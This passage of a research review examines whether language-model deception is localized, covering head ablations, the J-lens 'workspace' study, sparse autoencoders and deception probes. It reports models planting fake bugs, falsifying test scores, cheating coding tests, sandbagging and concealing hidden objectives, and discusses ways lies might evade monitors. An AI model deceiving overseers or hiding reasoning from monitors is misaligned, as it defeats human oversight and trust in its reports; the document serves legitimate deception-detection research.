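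Removing the shared heads from Gemma-2-2B raised the rate at which it agreed with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but hardly changed its accuracy on true-or-false questions. The heads seem to carry a signal that a statement is wrong, which the model uses to resist agreeing with the user. A head can therefore be active during a lie because it registers the truth that the lie contradicts, and removing such a head to stop the model from lying would make it less honest.

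### Self-repair

Heads A and B in our example are redundant all along, but a network can also compensate in response to damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer in a language model recalling facts, another layer compensated. The result was surprising because it also appeared in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

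McGrath and colleagues also found that late neuron blocks reduce the probability of whichever token is currently most likely. This effect could partly repair the output after an ablation even if no other component takes over the ablated one's function. If the ablation makes the leading token less likely, the late blocks suppress it less, and the token recovers part of the probability it lost.

Suppose head A lowers *d* by 3 during a lie. A later head, C, has no effect while A is active but lowers *d* by 2 when A is silent. Ablating A then raises *d* by only 1. That small change understates A's role in the intact model, where the whole reduction of 3 comes from A, but it does show that removing A isn't enough to stop the model from lying.

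The usual reply is that self-repair is partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in many models after ablating single heads, but it typically restored only part of the head's contribution, and the amount varied a lot from prompt to prompt. An ablation therefore tends to understate what a component does, so self-repair more easily explains a missing effect than a large one. If ablating a component greatly reduces lying but leaves honest answers intact, that is good evidence that the component matters for the lie.

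The result of Huan and colleagues holds up well by this standard, partly because they chose each new head with the earlier ones already silenced. If head C had taken over from head A, its contribution would have become visible at the next step, and the search could have picked it. The 12 heads may therefore well include backups. A search that ranked all the heads in the intact model would have missed any backup that becomes active only when other heads are silenced.

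### Where a lie happens and where to stop it

Knowing correctly where a network handles something may not help much in changing it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues showed this for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Earlier researchers had located facts by adding noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restoring the activations in one place to see if the answer came back. Others used such results to choose which layer's weights to edit to make the model state a different fact. Hase and colleagues found that the size of a layer's effect in the restoration experiments predicted almost nothing about how well an edit to that layer would work. They could often change a fact by editing layers far from where it seemed to be stored.

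This makes sense because every layer adds to the same residual stream. A fact may enter the stream at one layer, but any later layer can overwrite it before the model answers. The same could be true of lies. A successful intervention on some heads shows that the lie can be interrupted there, which is useful to a developer, but not that the model decides to lie there. Conversely, the heads with the largest patching effects may not be the best ones to change.

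There may also be more than one correct account of which components matter. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR. The networks were small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, and many different circuits reproduced the same behavior perfectly. In our table, someone looking for the smallest patch that makes the model honest could correctly report either head A or head B.

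A language model has too many possible sets of attention heads to test them all. There are about 2.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 12 heads from 1,024, and a greedy search like that of Huan and colleagues checks about 12,000 combinations. It can find a set that works, but it can't rule out others. If removing one set stops every lie, it doesn't matter whether removing another would too. But if a set was found by patching, and other sets work equally well, there is reason to doubt that the lie depends on any one of them.

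Features labeled in advance have not done better so far. Automated systems can label each feature from a sparse autoencoder by describing what it seems to respond to. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested features with labels about deception in models that were lying strategically in a game. The features' activity did not reliably indicate the lies, and changing it did not control them. The labels may have been wrong, in which case suitable features could still exist.

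### What a test of necessity would need

The patching and ablation studies show that a small share of attention heads matters for instructed lies in a range of models, and that some heads matter for particular deceptive sentences in four reasoning models that were not told to deceive. These results are stronger than a skeptic might have expected in 2023, but they fall well short of what the region reading requires, because none of the studies shows that a model could not deceive without those heads.

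A better test would, like Merrill and Srivastava's, choose attention heads using one kind of lie and then keep that selection fixed. The researchers would remove those heads, rather than patch in honest outputs, and let the model respond freely to situations where other kinds of lies would help it. They would count every deception, however the model phrased it. They would also check that the model still knew the facts, answered questions that called for honest answers as well as before, and followed other unusual instructions. Removing the same number of random heads would show how much of the effect came from general damage to the model.

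If the model still lied, researchers would search for the heads it was now using, remove those too, and repeat. If every kind of lie disappeared after they had removed only a small set of heads, that would support the view that the model lies through identifiable regions. If they had to keep removing heads until its honest answers also broke down, the model probably has no components dedicated to lying.

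Finally, they would train the damaged model to lie again while keeping the removed heads disabled. If it relearned after a few dozen examples, another way of lying would have been easy to learn, and a model under pressure to avoid a monitor might develop it during ordinary training. If it needed about as much training as a model learning an entirely new skill, they could fairly call the heads close to indispensable for that model.

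## Whether unspoken reasoning passes through a shared internal workspace

A model with no heads reserved for lying might still be unable to plan a lie in private if its intermediate conclusions on every subject had to pass through one common channel. The backup manager's decision to blame a slow connection would go through this channel, and so would its plans for honest work. As with the search in the chess program, removing the channel would stop the honest plans too, but an observer who could read the channel would see the model forming the cover story. This is probably the most plausible remaining version of the region reading, since it only requires researchers to find a part for deliberate reasoning, which they could study in honest models.

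Such a channel could be either the text a model writes before it answers or something inside the network.

### Plans too long for one pass

Each layer of a transformer can use only what earlier layers have computed, even when it draws on other positions in the text. An attention head in layer 30 can fetch information from any earlier token, but only information that the first 29 layers produced there. In a network with 80 layers, a chain of steps that each depend on the one before can therefore be at most 80 layers long, even if the text has 100,000 tokens. Writing a token allows a longer chain, because the token goes back in at the first layer.

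A model can run out of layers after a few steps of unspoken reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and looked for the intermediate results inside it. The value 21 reached the top of their readout at around 71% of the model's depth, 42 about 8 percentage points deeper, and 49 only in the final layers. A model would probably have to write down a calculation with ten such steps.

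The same should hold for a long plan to deceive, if the model has to work it out on the spot. The limit applies to the length of a chain of reasoning, not to the total amount of computation, since a layer can do many computations in parallel. It also doesn't apply to conclusions the model learned in training, so a model that often denied failures in training doesn't need to work out again why it should deny another.

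The argument also doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes. Written reasoning is easy to record because one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, far less than a vector of several thousand numbers. But a model could in principle encode intermediate results for its own later use in its choice of innocent-sounding words. Smith and colleagues judged in 2025 that written reasoning was a sound basis for labeling deception in the models of that time.

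A model doesn't have to write out a short plan. It could reason that the auditor hasn't read the log and that a slow connection fits what she knows, and so decide to blame the connection. This takes about as many steps as the sum, and a capable model might do it in a single pass. An observer would then have to look inside the network to catch the lie before the model tells it.

### Words the model is poised to say

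The search for an internal channel borrows from global workspace theory in neuroscience. As Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe the theory in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the brain has many specialized processors that work separately, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. People can then talk about the information, hold it in mind and use it for whatever they are doing. Monitoring a language model this way requires only that the model have a similar arrangement, whether or not that would make it conscious.

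Gurnee and colleagues started from the first of these abilities and looked for representations that a model is disposed to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or *J-lens*, works as follows:

1. Take the residual stream vector *h* at layer ℓ and position *t*. A small change to it will change the final layer's vector at that position and at every later one. To a first approximation, a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes the effect.
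2. Average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 ordinary pieces of text:

*J*ℓ = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)], for all *t*′ ≥ *t*.

3. Multiply the result by the matrix *W*, which the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token. Each row of *WJ*ℓ is then a direction in layer ℓ that belongs to one token.

To read an activation, the researchers score it against all these directions and list the tokens with the highest scores. The list is useful because the directions are averaged over a thousand texts. Pushing the activations toward "spider" makes the model more likely to say "8" in a question about how many legs a spider has, and might make it more likely to say "web" in a Halloween story. Averaging mostly removes these context-specific effects, leaving a general tendency to say "spider" at some point.

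A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens directions together can span the entire space, and a region defined as their span would include every activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* more narrowly, as the set of weighted sums of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the closest such sum to it. These components account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

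The J-space is thus not a region in either sense we have used. It is not a set of components, and Dehaene and Naccache stress that it is spread over ordinary neurons that also carry other content. It isn't a subspace either, because there is a limit on how many directions can be combined. But people can find it in advance without any examples of lies, which was mostly not true of the sets of attention heads in earlier studies.

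### Changing the unspoken steps

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In its middle layers, the J-lens lists *spider*, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's *spider* and *ant* coordinates, so that values of 5 and 1, for example, would become 1 and 5, and left everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6".

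Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps also changed the model's plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed *fight* before the model had begun the next line. Swapping it for *light* changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

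These results show that the J-space can carry a step of reasoning, but the model might have had other ways to carry it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues derived a direction for each unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it, and swapped each part separately. They then swapped the outside part again while holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. They ran a similar test in which the model thought of something, such as a sport, and then named it.

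| Task | Swap inside the J-space | Swap outside it | Swap outside it, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item it thought of (new item among the top five outputs) | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a two-step question (new answer is the top output) | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The last column is the best evidence for a common channel. The part outside the J-space did change some answers, but mostly because later layers used it to write the concept into the J-space. Blocking that route removed most of the effect.

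To delete the contents of the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on translation, summarizing and completing analogies dropped well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and finding an answer in a passage were almost unaffected. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, which suggests that written reasoning can partly replace the J-space. In its summary, Anthropic says that a model without its J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which seems a little strong given how many tests it still passed.

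In a test that asked different questions about the same concept, swapping one country for another gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping one number word for another never did at normal strength. The model may do simple arithmetic on small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for those numbers. Either would be a problem for someone monitoring a model that falsifies accounts.

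In the same commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that he replicated the core findings on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a working memory of this kind. He also thinks they clearly don't always use it, and he expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

### What the model can do without it

Whether a concealed plan must pass through the J-space depends on which computations can avoid it. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced *Spanish* with *French* in its J-space while it read the question. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The model used its knowledge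 of the language in all four tasks, and only the first two depended on the J-space.

Sometimes the information isn't in the J-space. When a model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to keep track of its character count to break lines in the right place. During this task the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

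The researchers call tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic", and they admit that they can't predict which tasks will be automatic. Nanda suggests that the division arises because a concept that many parts of the network produce and use, such as basketball, benefits from a standard direction that they all share. If only one circuit produces a piece of information and only one other circuit reads it, the two can use a private direction instead.

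### Tests of concealment

One small experiment is directly relevant to withholding an answer. The model read a sentence that implied a country, for instance by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either that country or any country the sentence was *not* about. Deleting the J-lens direction for *France* in layers 38 to 54, the early part of the workspace, hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But it made the model about five times as likely to say France when it was supposed to avoid it. Deleting the direction for another country had a much smaller effect.

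So the model seems to need a word in its J-space to avoid saying it on request, although it can say the word without having it there. If the backup manager hides a failure in the same way, *failure* should be readable in its J-space while it does so. A developer who deleted the word might also inadvertently make the model reveal the failure. But leaving out a country's name is very different from keeping a secret, and the model was following an instruction in both conditions.

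Models also have limited control over what appears in the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues told them not to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence, it appeared about as often as when the prompt merely mentioned it. Telling them it was irrelevant made it appear less often, but didn't eliminate it. This is mildly reassuring about models that try to hide their thoughts from a monitor. The result is less informative about what would happen if developers trained a model against the lens, because training can change the network itself.

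In a more worrying experiment, the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. *Python* rose in the J-lens readout, but the output of a probe that detected the programming language without using the J-space barely changed. The J-space can therefore hold something the model is only imagining while the rest of the network still represents what is actually there. A deceptive model that concentrated on its cover story might fill the workspace with it. The truth would still be in the activations, but someone reading only the J-space could miss it.

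The lens has also shown signs of concealment in models that Anthropic released. In a session from its pre-release audit, Opus 4.6 looked for a bug in a codebase and found none. It then decided to plant a bug and present it as one it had discovered. In the lens output, *panic* appeared at the comma where the model changed its plan, and *fake* appeared as it wrote the verb "add", before its text contained any word connected with deception. In another session, it edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system, and *manipulation* appeared while it typed the false values.

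*Fake* was near the top of the list in several other cases, but it can't have meant the same thing each time.

| Situation | Words in the readout | What was fake |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 plants a bug | *panic*, *fake* | The model's own discovery |
| Opus 4.5 reads search results that an auditor invented, and leaves them out of its reply | *fake*, *injection*, *fraud* | The search results |
| Sonnet 4.5 reads emails that would let it blackmail an executive | *fake*, *fictional*, *leverage* | The whole scenario |
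| A model that cheats on coding tests starts an ordinary answer | *fake*, *secretly*, *trick* | Nothing in the conversation |

A list of words doesn't show how the words relate to each other. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is serious for detecting deception because a model that is deceiving and a model that suspects deception may produce similar lists. In another Opus 4.6 session, *hiding* appeared before the model had anything to hide. The researchers trace this to the system prompt, which described the model's tool use as private. They found these examples by reading transcripts by hand, and the examples don't show how often the same words appear in honest work.

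The blackmail case also shows that a model can think of a plan without adopting it. *Leverage* and *threatening* appeared in the readout before the model replied, yet it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers deleted directions for words such as *fake*, *fictional* and *simulation*, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its belief that the situation was a test had evidently restrained it a little. But the intact model stated this belief openly in its written reasoning 71% of the time.

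In these cases, the researchers never deleted the words for a deceptive plan and checked whether the deception stopped. They came closest with an experiment on honesty. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them, then tested it without interruptions. In the test, they gave the model 27 transcripts in which an agent had planted a bug and asked it for a progress report. On a scale from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real, training lowered the average from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting 176 directions for words like *honest* and *ethical* raised it back to 0.22. The same deletion left the untrained model at 0.25. The trained model's honesty therefore depended on the J-space, but the experiment didn't test whether the untrained model's dishonesty did.

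### Models built to hide something

Two model organisms allow a stricter test because they can be compared with an unaltered model. MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained a model on documents about cheating on coding tests and then let it practice in coding environments, where it learned to cheat. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests. At the start of its answers, words such as *fake* and *secretly* were common in the readout, while they were almost absent in the baseline model. These words were already common after the model had been trained on the documents, before it had practiced cheating, so they may reflect what the model had learned about itself, or simply the subject of the documents, more than any plan for the answer it was about to write.

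The other model came from an audit in which Marks and colleagues tested whether teams with different kinds of access could discover a hidden objective. They had trained it to believe that the systems scoring its answers have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and it learned to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. At the start of the model's replies, *reward* and *bias* were among the J-lens's top 25 words, even when the question was what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the objective. The logit lens, an older method that applies *W* directly without the averaged Jacobian, showed neither word in the model with the objective.

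This is a good result for monitoring, although the readout contained words for what the model was hiding, not for the act of hiding it. The same words also appeared during simple multiplication, so they didn't show when the model was lying. The researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't would have seen *reward* and *bias* in a list of mostly words like *assistant* and *chat*, and would have had to realize that they mattered.

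### Sparse autoencoders and features labeled "deception"

The J-lens can only name things that have a name of one token. It shows blackmail as *black*, for example, and leaves the reader to guess the rest. *Sparse autoencoders* don't have this restriction, because they learn their directions from the activations themselves. An autoencoder has a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on. For each activation *h*, it computes a strength *f*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every direction and tries to rebuild *h* as

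*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training typically minimizes

‖*h* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term penalizes poor reconstructions, and the second penalizes using many features at once. If the method works well, each activation becomes a short list of features from a dictionary that may contain a million.

A feature's label describes the texts that most activated the feature. If those are stories about con artists, "deception" is a reasonable label, but the feature may represent deception as a topic. A model that tells the auditor about a slow connection is not writing about deception, so the feature need not be active. This would explain why features with such labels failed to track strategic lies in *The Secret Agenda*.

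The J-space can help researchers choose better candidate deception features. Gurnee and colleagues measured how closely each feature aligned with a small number of J-lens directions. Excluding features that just trigger the next word, only about 15% aligned clearly, even in the most favorable layers. Features with little alignment were mostly about grammar and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. A deception feature in the well-aligned 15% would be more likely to take part in the model's reasoning than one outside it. In the early workspace layers, the best-aligned features had more effect on the next layer than the J-lens directions did, so they may be closer to the format the model uses.

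Neither tool is clearly better for auditing so far. In a trial with six transcripts, an automated investigator did modestly better with the J-lens than with sparse autoencoder features on four counts and worse on one. A third method, which trains a model to describe activations in whole sentences, did much better than the J-lens on a case of hidden motivation. Opus 4.6 had seen a rule that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for a random odd number, it answered 42. The J-lens showed *reward*, but the investigator couldn't tell from this whether the model knew it was serving a hidden goal. But the comparison was biased toward the third method, because the answer key came from its own readings.

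### Could a lie avoid the workspace?

The experiments make it plausible that a model needs its J-space to combine facts in a way it hasn't practiced, as a liar must when fitting a new story to a particular listener. To conclude that every deceptive plan must be visible, we would also have to assume that all such plans come from this kind of flexible reasoning and that the lens detects all of it. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that all strategic thinking passes through the J-space.

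The failed swaps for number words already cast doubt on the second assumption. The first could fail for habits. A circuit that links a cue to a trained denial may have no other use, in which case, by Nanda's reasoning, it wouldn't need a shared format. The denial could then work like the character count in the line-break task, which guides behavior without entering the J-space.

Deception could also start as deliberate reasoning and become automatic. A model might at first work out that the auditor hasn't read the log, with every step visible in its J-space. If training rewarded the resulting lies often enough, the network might learn to produce the excuse directly from the failed backup, without those intermediate steps. A J-space monitor would then detect less of the deception as the model got better at it.

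Commentators have also questioned how central the workspace is. In their part of the commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors point out that the brain's workspace is thought to connect a set of well-defined modules, while a language model may consist of many circuits that are integrated to different degrees. Some of these circuits might never receive anything from the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers bore little relation to how it had actually done so. What a model can report about its reasoning may therefore be incomplete or even inaccurate.

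Training might widen this gap. The experiment with ethical reflections showed that teaching a model to say certain things when asked can bring the corresponding concepts into its J-space even when nobody asks. Teaching it never to say something, even when asked, might conceivably keep the corresponding concept out. However, the lens still found the hidden objective in the model that had learned to conceal it, which is some evidence against this worry.

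Swaps could help to distinguish planned lies from automatic ones. Suppose the backup manager lies to auditors and tells engineers the truth. While the model talks to an auditor, a researcher could swap *auditor* for *engineer* in its J-space without changing the conversation. If the model then admitted the failure, its choice to lie would depend on a representation that a monitor can read. If it kept lying, the lie might be automatic, or the lens might have the wrong direction for *auditor*. To find out which, the researcher could ask the model who it was talking to. If it answered "an engineer" but still gave the excuse meant for the auditor, the lie would very probably depend on something other than the swapped representation.

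## Whether different kinds of deception share one internal signature

A lie that bypasses the J-space may still produce activations that resemble those of other lies. If the resemblance is close enough, people can build a monitor without knowing how the model lies, as long as they have examples of some lies and a probe that also works on the rest.

As before, a linear probe scores each activation vector *h* with the weighted sum

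*w*·*h* + *b*.

The usual version, logistic regression, converts this sum into a probability of deception and adjusts *w* and *b* to fit the labels. It normally also penalizes large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples can easily fit chance patterns in the data. A simpler method sets *w* to the average activation on deceptive examples minus the average on honest ones. Since a response has many tokens, researchers also have to decide whether to use the activation at one token or average over several.

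Testing the probe on new examples from the same dataset shows that it has not just memorized its training examples. But the probe can still use anything that separates lies from honest answers throughout that dataset, such as the wording of the prompts. A *transfer* test applies the probe to a different dataset, where only cues that both datasets share can help. The AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples, so *b* doesn't affect it. A monitor also needs a threshold, and a probe that ranks new answers perfectly could still flag all of them.

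### Truth directions

This research began with true and false statements rather than lies. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama 2 models simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and recorded the residual stream at the punctuation mark that ended each one. When they plotted these activations along the two directions of greatest variance, the true statements separated from the false ones. The separation reflected more than how likely the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the larger model assigned "France" the highest probability of any country, and it generally assigned true negated statements about cities lower probabilities than false ones.

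The direction that separated true statements from false ones was often, but not always, the same for different kinds of statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for "larger than" statements about numbers was opposite to the direction for "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions were the same. A shared signature may therefore emerge as models get larger.

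Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on statements containing "not". They approximated the activation for a statement about topic *i* as

*a* = *μ*ᵢ + *τt*_G + *τpt*_P.

Here *μ*ᵢ is the average activation for the topic, *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction *t*_G always points from false to true. The other direction, *t*_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

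Suppose we train a difference-in-means probe on affirmative statements alone. It learns the direction *t*_G + *t*_P. Among negated statements, moving from false to true changes the activation by 2(*t*_G − *t*_P), so the probe's score changes by

2(*t*_G + *t*_P)·(*t*_G − *t*_P) = 2(|*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²).

If the two directions are equally strong, true and false negated statements get the same score, and the probe does no better than chance. If *t*_P is stronger, the probe ranks true negated statements below false ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels *t*_P and leaves *t*_G.

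In Llama 3 8B, *t*_G separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. The AUROC of *t*_P was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. As in the square of beliefs and assertions, an AUROC near 0 doesn't mean that the information is missing. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. A classifier built on these directions and trained only on simple factual statements was 94% accurate at identifying lies that the model itself told in more realistic scenarios.

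### From one good probe to uneven results

A truth direction can detect a lie only if the lie contains a false statement. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues instead tried to detect the intention to deceive, using a method described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). They presented the same factual statement as the model's response to two prompts, one telling it to pretend to be honest and the other telling it to pretend to be deceptive. They left out the last five tokens, which usually left a fragment such as "The blue whale is the", without the word that made the statement true or false. The probe therefore had to learn which prompt the model was following.

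This probe also worked in settings very different from its training data. In one, a model acting as a stock trader profits from an illegal tip and hides this from its manager. In another, a model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 for such tests, and a later account gives 0.999 for Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on remarks about whales detected a trader's cover story, so the two cases probably have something in common internally. But the probe also flagged some completely honest responses.

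Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same two prompts on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 on a set from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict beliefs they otherwise state. Some of the drop may come from using a smaller model. The activations probably don't lack the relevant information, because probes trained and tested within a single dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

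The researchers then wrote pairs of prompts for 16 types of deception, including bluffs, hoaxes and white lies, and trained a probe on each. The average AUROC over the ten datasets rose as follows:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original pair of prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

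Some probes suit particular datasets better than other probes do. When the researchers chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. They needed the second half because picking the best probe after seeing the results would improve the score even if the differences between probes were noise.

It is less clear that each type of deception has its own signature. On artificial datasets for each type, the matching probe ranked among the top three in only 8 of 16 cases. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, false alarms, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, although people would not usually group forgery with white lies. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly share a signal for deceptive intent.

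They also trained 2,000 probes while varying the prompts, the facts, the layer and the token positions. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the facts explained only 2.5%. They take this as evidence that the probes detect types of intent, but it could equally mean that some prompts produce worse probes for every kind of deception. Either way, a single failed probe is weak evidence against a shared signature, since a different pair of sentences in the training prompt might have worked.

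### Perfect at home, reversed elsewhere

The most dramatic failures of transfer come from Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a single-author study of four Gemma 3 models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. It used three kinds of deception: false answers to factual questions, role-played deception, and statements that contradict the model's own beliefs. Each dataset had between 1,000 and 2,000 examples. These are the AUROCs for the largest model:

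| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Reversing the probe's output would turn its score of 0.147 into 0.853, so the probe is responding to something that differs between the lies and the honest answers in the new dataset. A score of 0.5 would not show this. A monitor would still fail, because nobody would know to reverse the output without labeled examples of the new kind of deception.

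Kumar concludes that the types of deception become more separate as models grow, but the evidence is thin. The probe that scored 0.147 in the largest model scored 0.217, 0.215 and 0.753 in the three smaller models, in increasing order of size, so there is no steady trend. Choosing the best layer for the target dataset did not help, so reading the wrong layer did not cause the failures.

The study also claims to have decisively rejected the idea that a single direction represents deception, but the comparison it relies on doesn't show this. Probes that used one principal component scored between 0.61 and 0.80, while probes that used five scored above 0.90 in every model. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, whatever the cause, so the first might mainly reflect the answer's length or subject. The ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, *w*,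 and it scored at least 0.998. The comparison therefore shows only that deception is not the main source of variation in these activations.

A further test found no statistically significant "deception subspace", even within one kind of lie. It compared the principal components of the differences between deceptive and honest activations with the components after randomly reversing the signs of those differences. If each reversal applied to a whole vector, the test could hardly have detected a subspace even if one existed, because principal components depend on the products of pairs of coordinates within each vector, and reversing every sign leaves those products unchanged.

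In the factual dataset, the model gave the right answer in between 29% and 41% of the examples labeled deceptive, although its prompt told it to lie. The probe scored these failed lies as highly as the successful ones, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both in the two models tested, so it seems to have detected the deceptive prompt. This makes the table harder to interpret, because if each probe mainly learned the prompts of its own dataset, the probes would fail on each other's data even if all three kinds of lie had the same signature.

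The probes also failed when the model was asked to answer in the style of a pirate, a robot or one of six other characters. In the largest model, the average AUROC fell to 0.485. Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data, and the new probe averaged 0.983 on the other four. The added examples explain only part of this improvement, because the second experiment used a different layer, where a probe trained without them already averaged 0.921. Still, varied training helped in both models where Kumar tried it, and the information was evidently still present when the earlier probes failed.

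The same study provides little information about where the signal is strongest. The interval for the best layer ran from layer 9 to layer 61 in the 62-layer model, and from layer 1 to layer 32 in a 34-layer model. When nearly every layer gives an almost perfect score, small chance differences in the data determine which layer scores highest. These results offer no support for a deception region confined to a few layers.

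### Can there be a hundred deception directions?

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, tried to count the directions that carry information about deception. They asked Qwen models, and DeepSeek versions of them trained for reasoning, to argue for right and wrong answers to quiz questions. Then they applied a procedure from *Null It Out* (2020):

1. Train a linear classifier to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones.
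2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along the classifier's direction.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains.
4. Repeat until the classifiers do no better than chance.

This took about 20 rounds for a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 for two of the larger models. The higher count doesn't necessarily mean that the larger models have almost a hundred separate deception signals.

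A small example shows why we can't count signals in this way. Suppose that lies differ from honest answers by an average of 1 in each of two coordinates, and that the second coordinate has three times as much random spread as the first. The best classifier relies mostly on the first coordinate, with weights proportional to (9, 1). If we remove that direction, the averages still differ by 0.88 along the remaining direction, so a second classifier can find a difference. If we had instead removed the direction (1, 1), which joins the two averages, they would no longer differ.

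The same holds with thousands of coordinates. *LEACE* (2023) proves that for a label with two values, removing the one direction between the class averages stops every linear classifier from extracting anything useful about the label from that data. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that, in experiments on gender information in word vectors, one such removal achieved roughly as much as 35 removals with the repeated procedure.

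The hundred rounds do show redundancy, so a developer who erased one probe's direction could not assume that the information was gone. This fits the earlier result of Moustafa and colleagues, whose probe scored almost as well after they erased the most useful directions. But Boxo and colleagues used only one kind of deception, so we can't tell from their count whether different kinds have different signatures. They also doubt that arguing for a wrong answer on request is true deception.

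### Transfer between models, formats and languages

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) makes the boldest claim for a common signature. Nyoma tested whether a probe trained on one model's lies could detect another's. Activations from two models may have different numbers of coordinates, and those coordinates may have unrelated meanings, so Nyoma first converted the activations to a common format. Nyoma ran each model on the same 48 neutral prompts, then represented every new activation as a list of 48 numbers, its cosine similarities to that model's activations on those prompts.

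Probes transferred between Qwen2.5, Phi-3 and SmolLM2 with an average AUROC of 0.933. The average fell to 0.821 when the test also changed the form of the lie from a role-play to a bluffing game or vice versa. Within one Qwen model, a probe trained on English lies about capital cities scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

These scores come from very little data. The comparison between models used 24 facts, and none of the models had more than 3.8 billion parameters. The honest prompts were also shorter than the lying ones. After Nyoma padded them to equal length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost 0. Padding did not affect the results across languages, but every lie in that test followed an instruction to play a fiction game. A model that represents this instruction similarly in English and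 Chinese would produce the same result. The transfer between role-play and bluffing is better evidence, though both formats asked the model to say something false.

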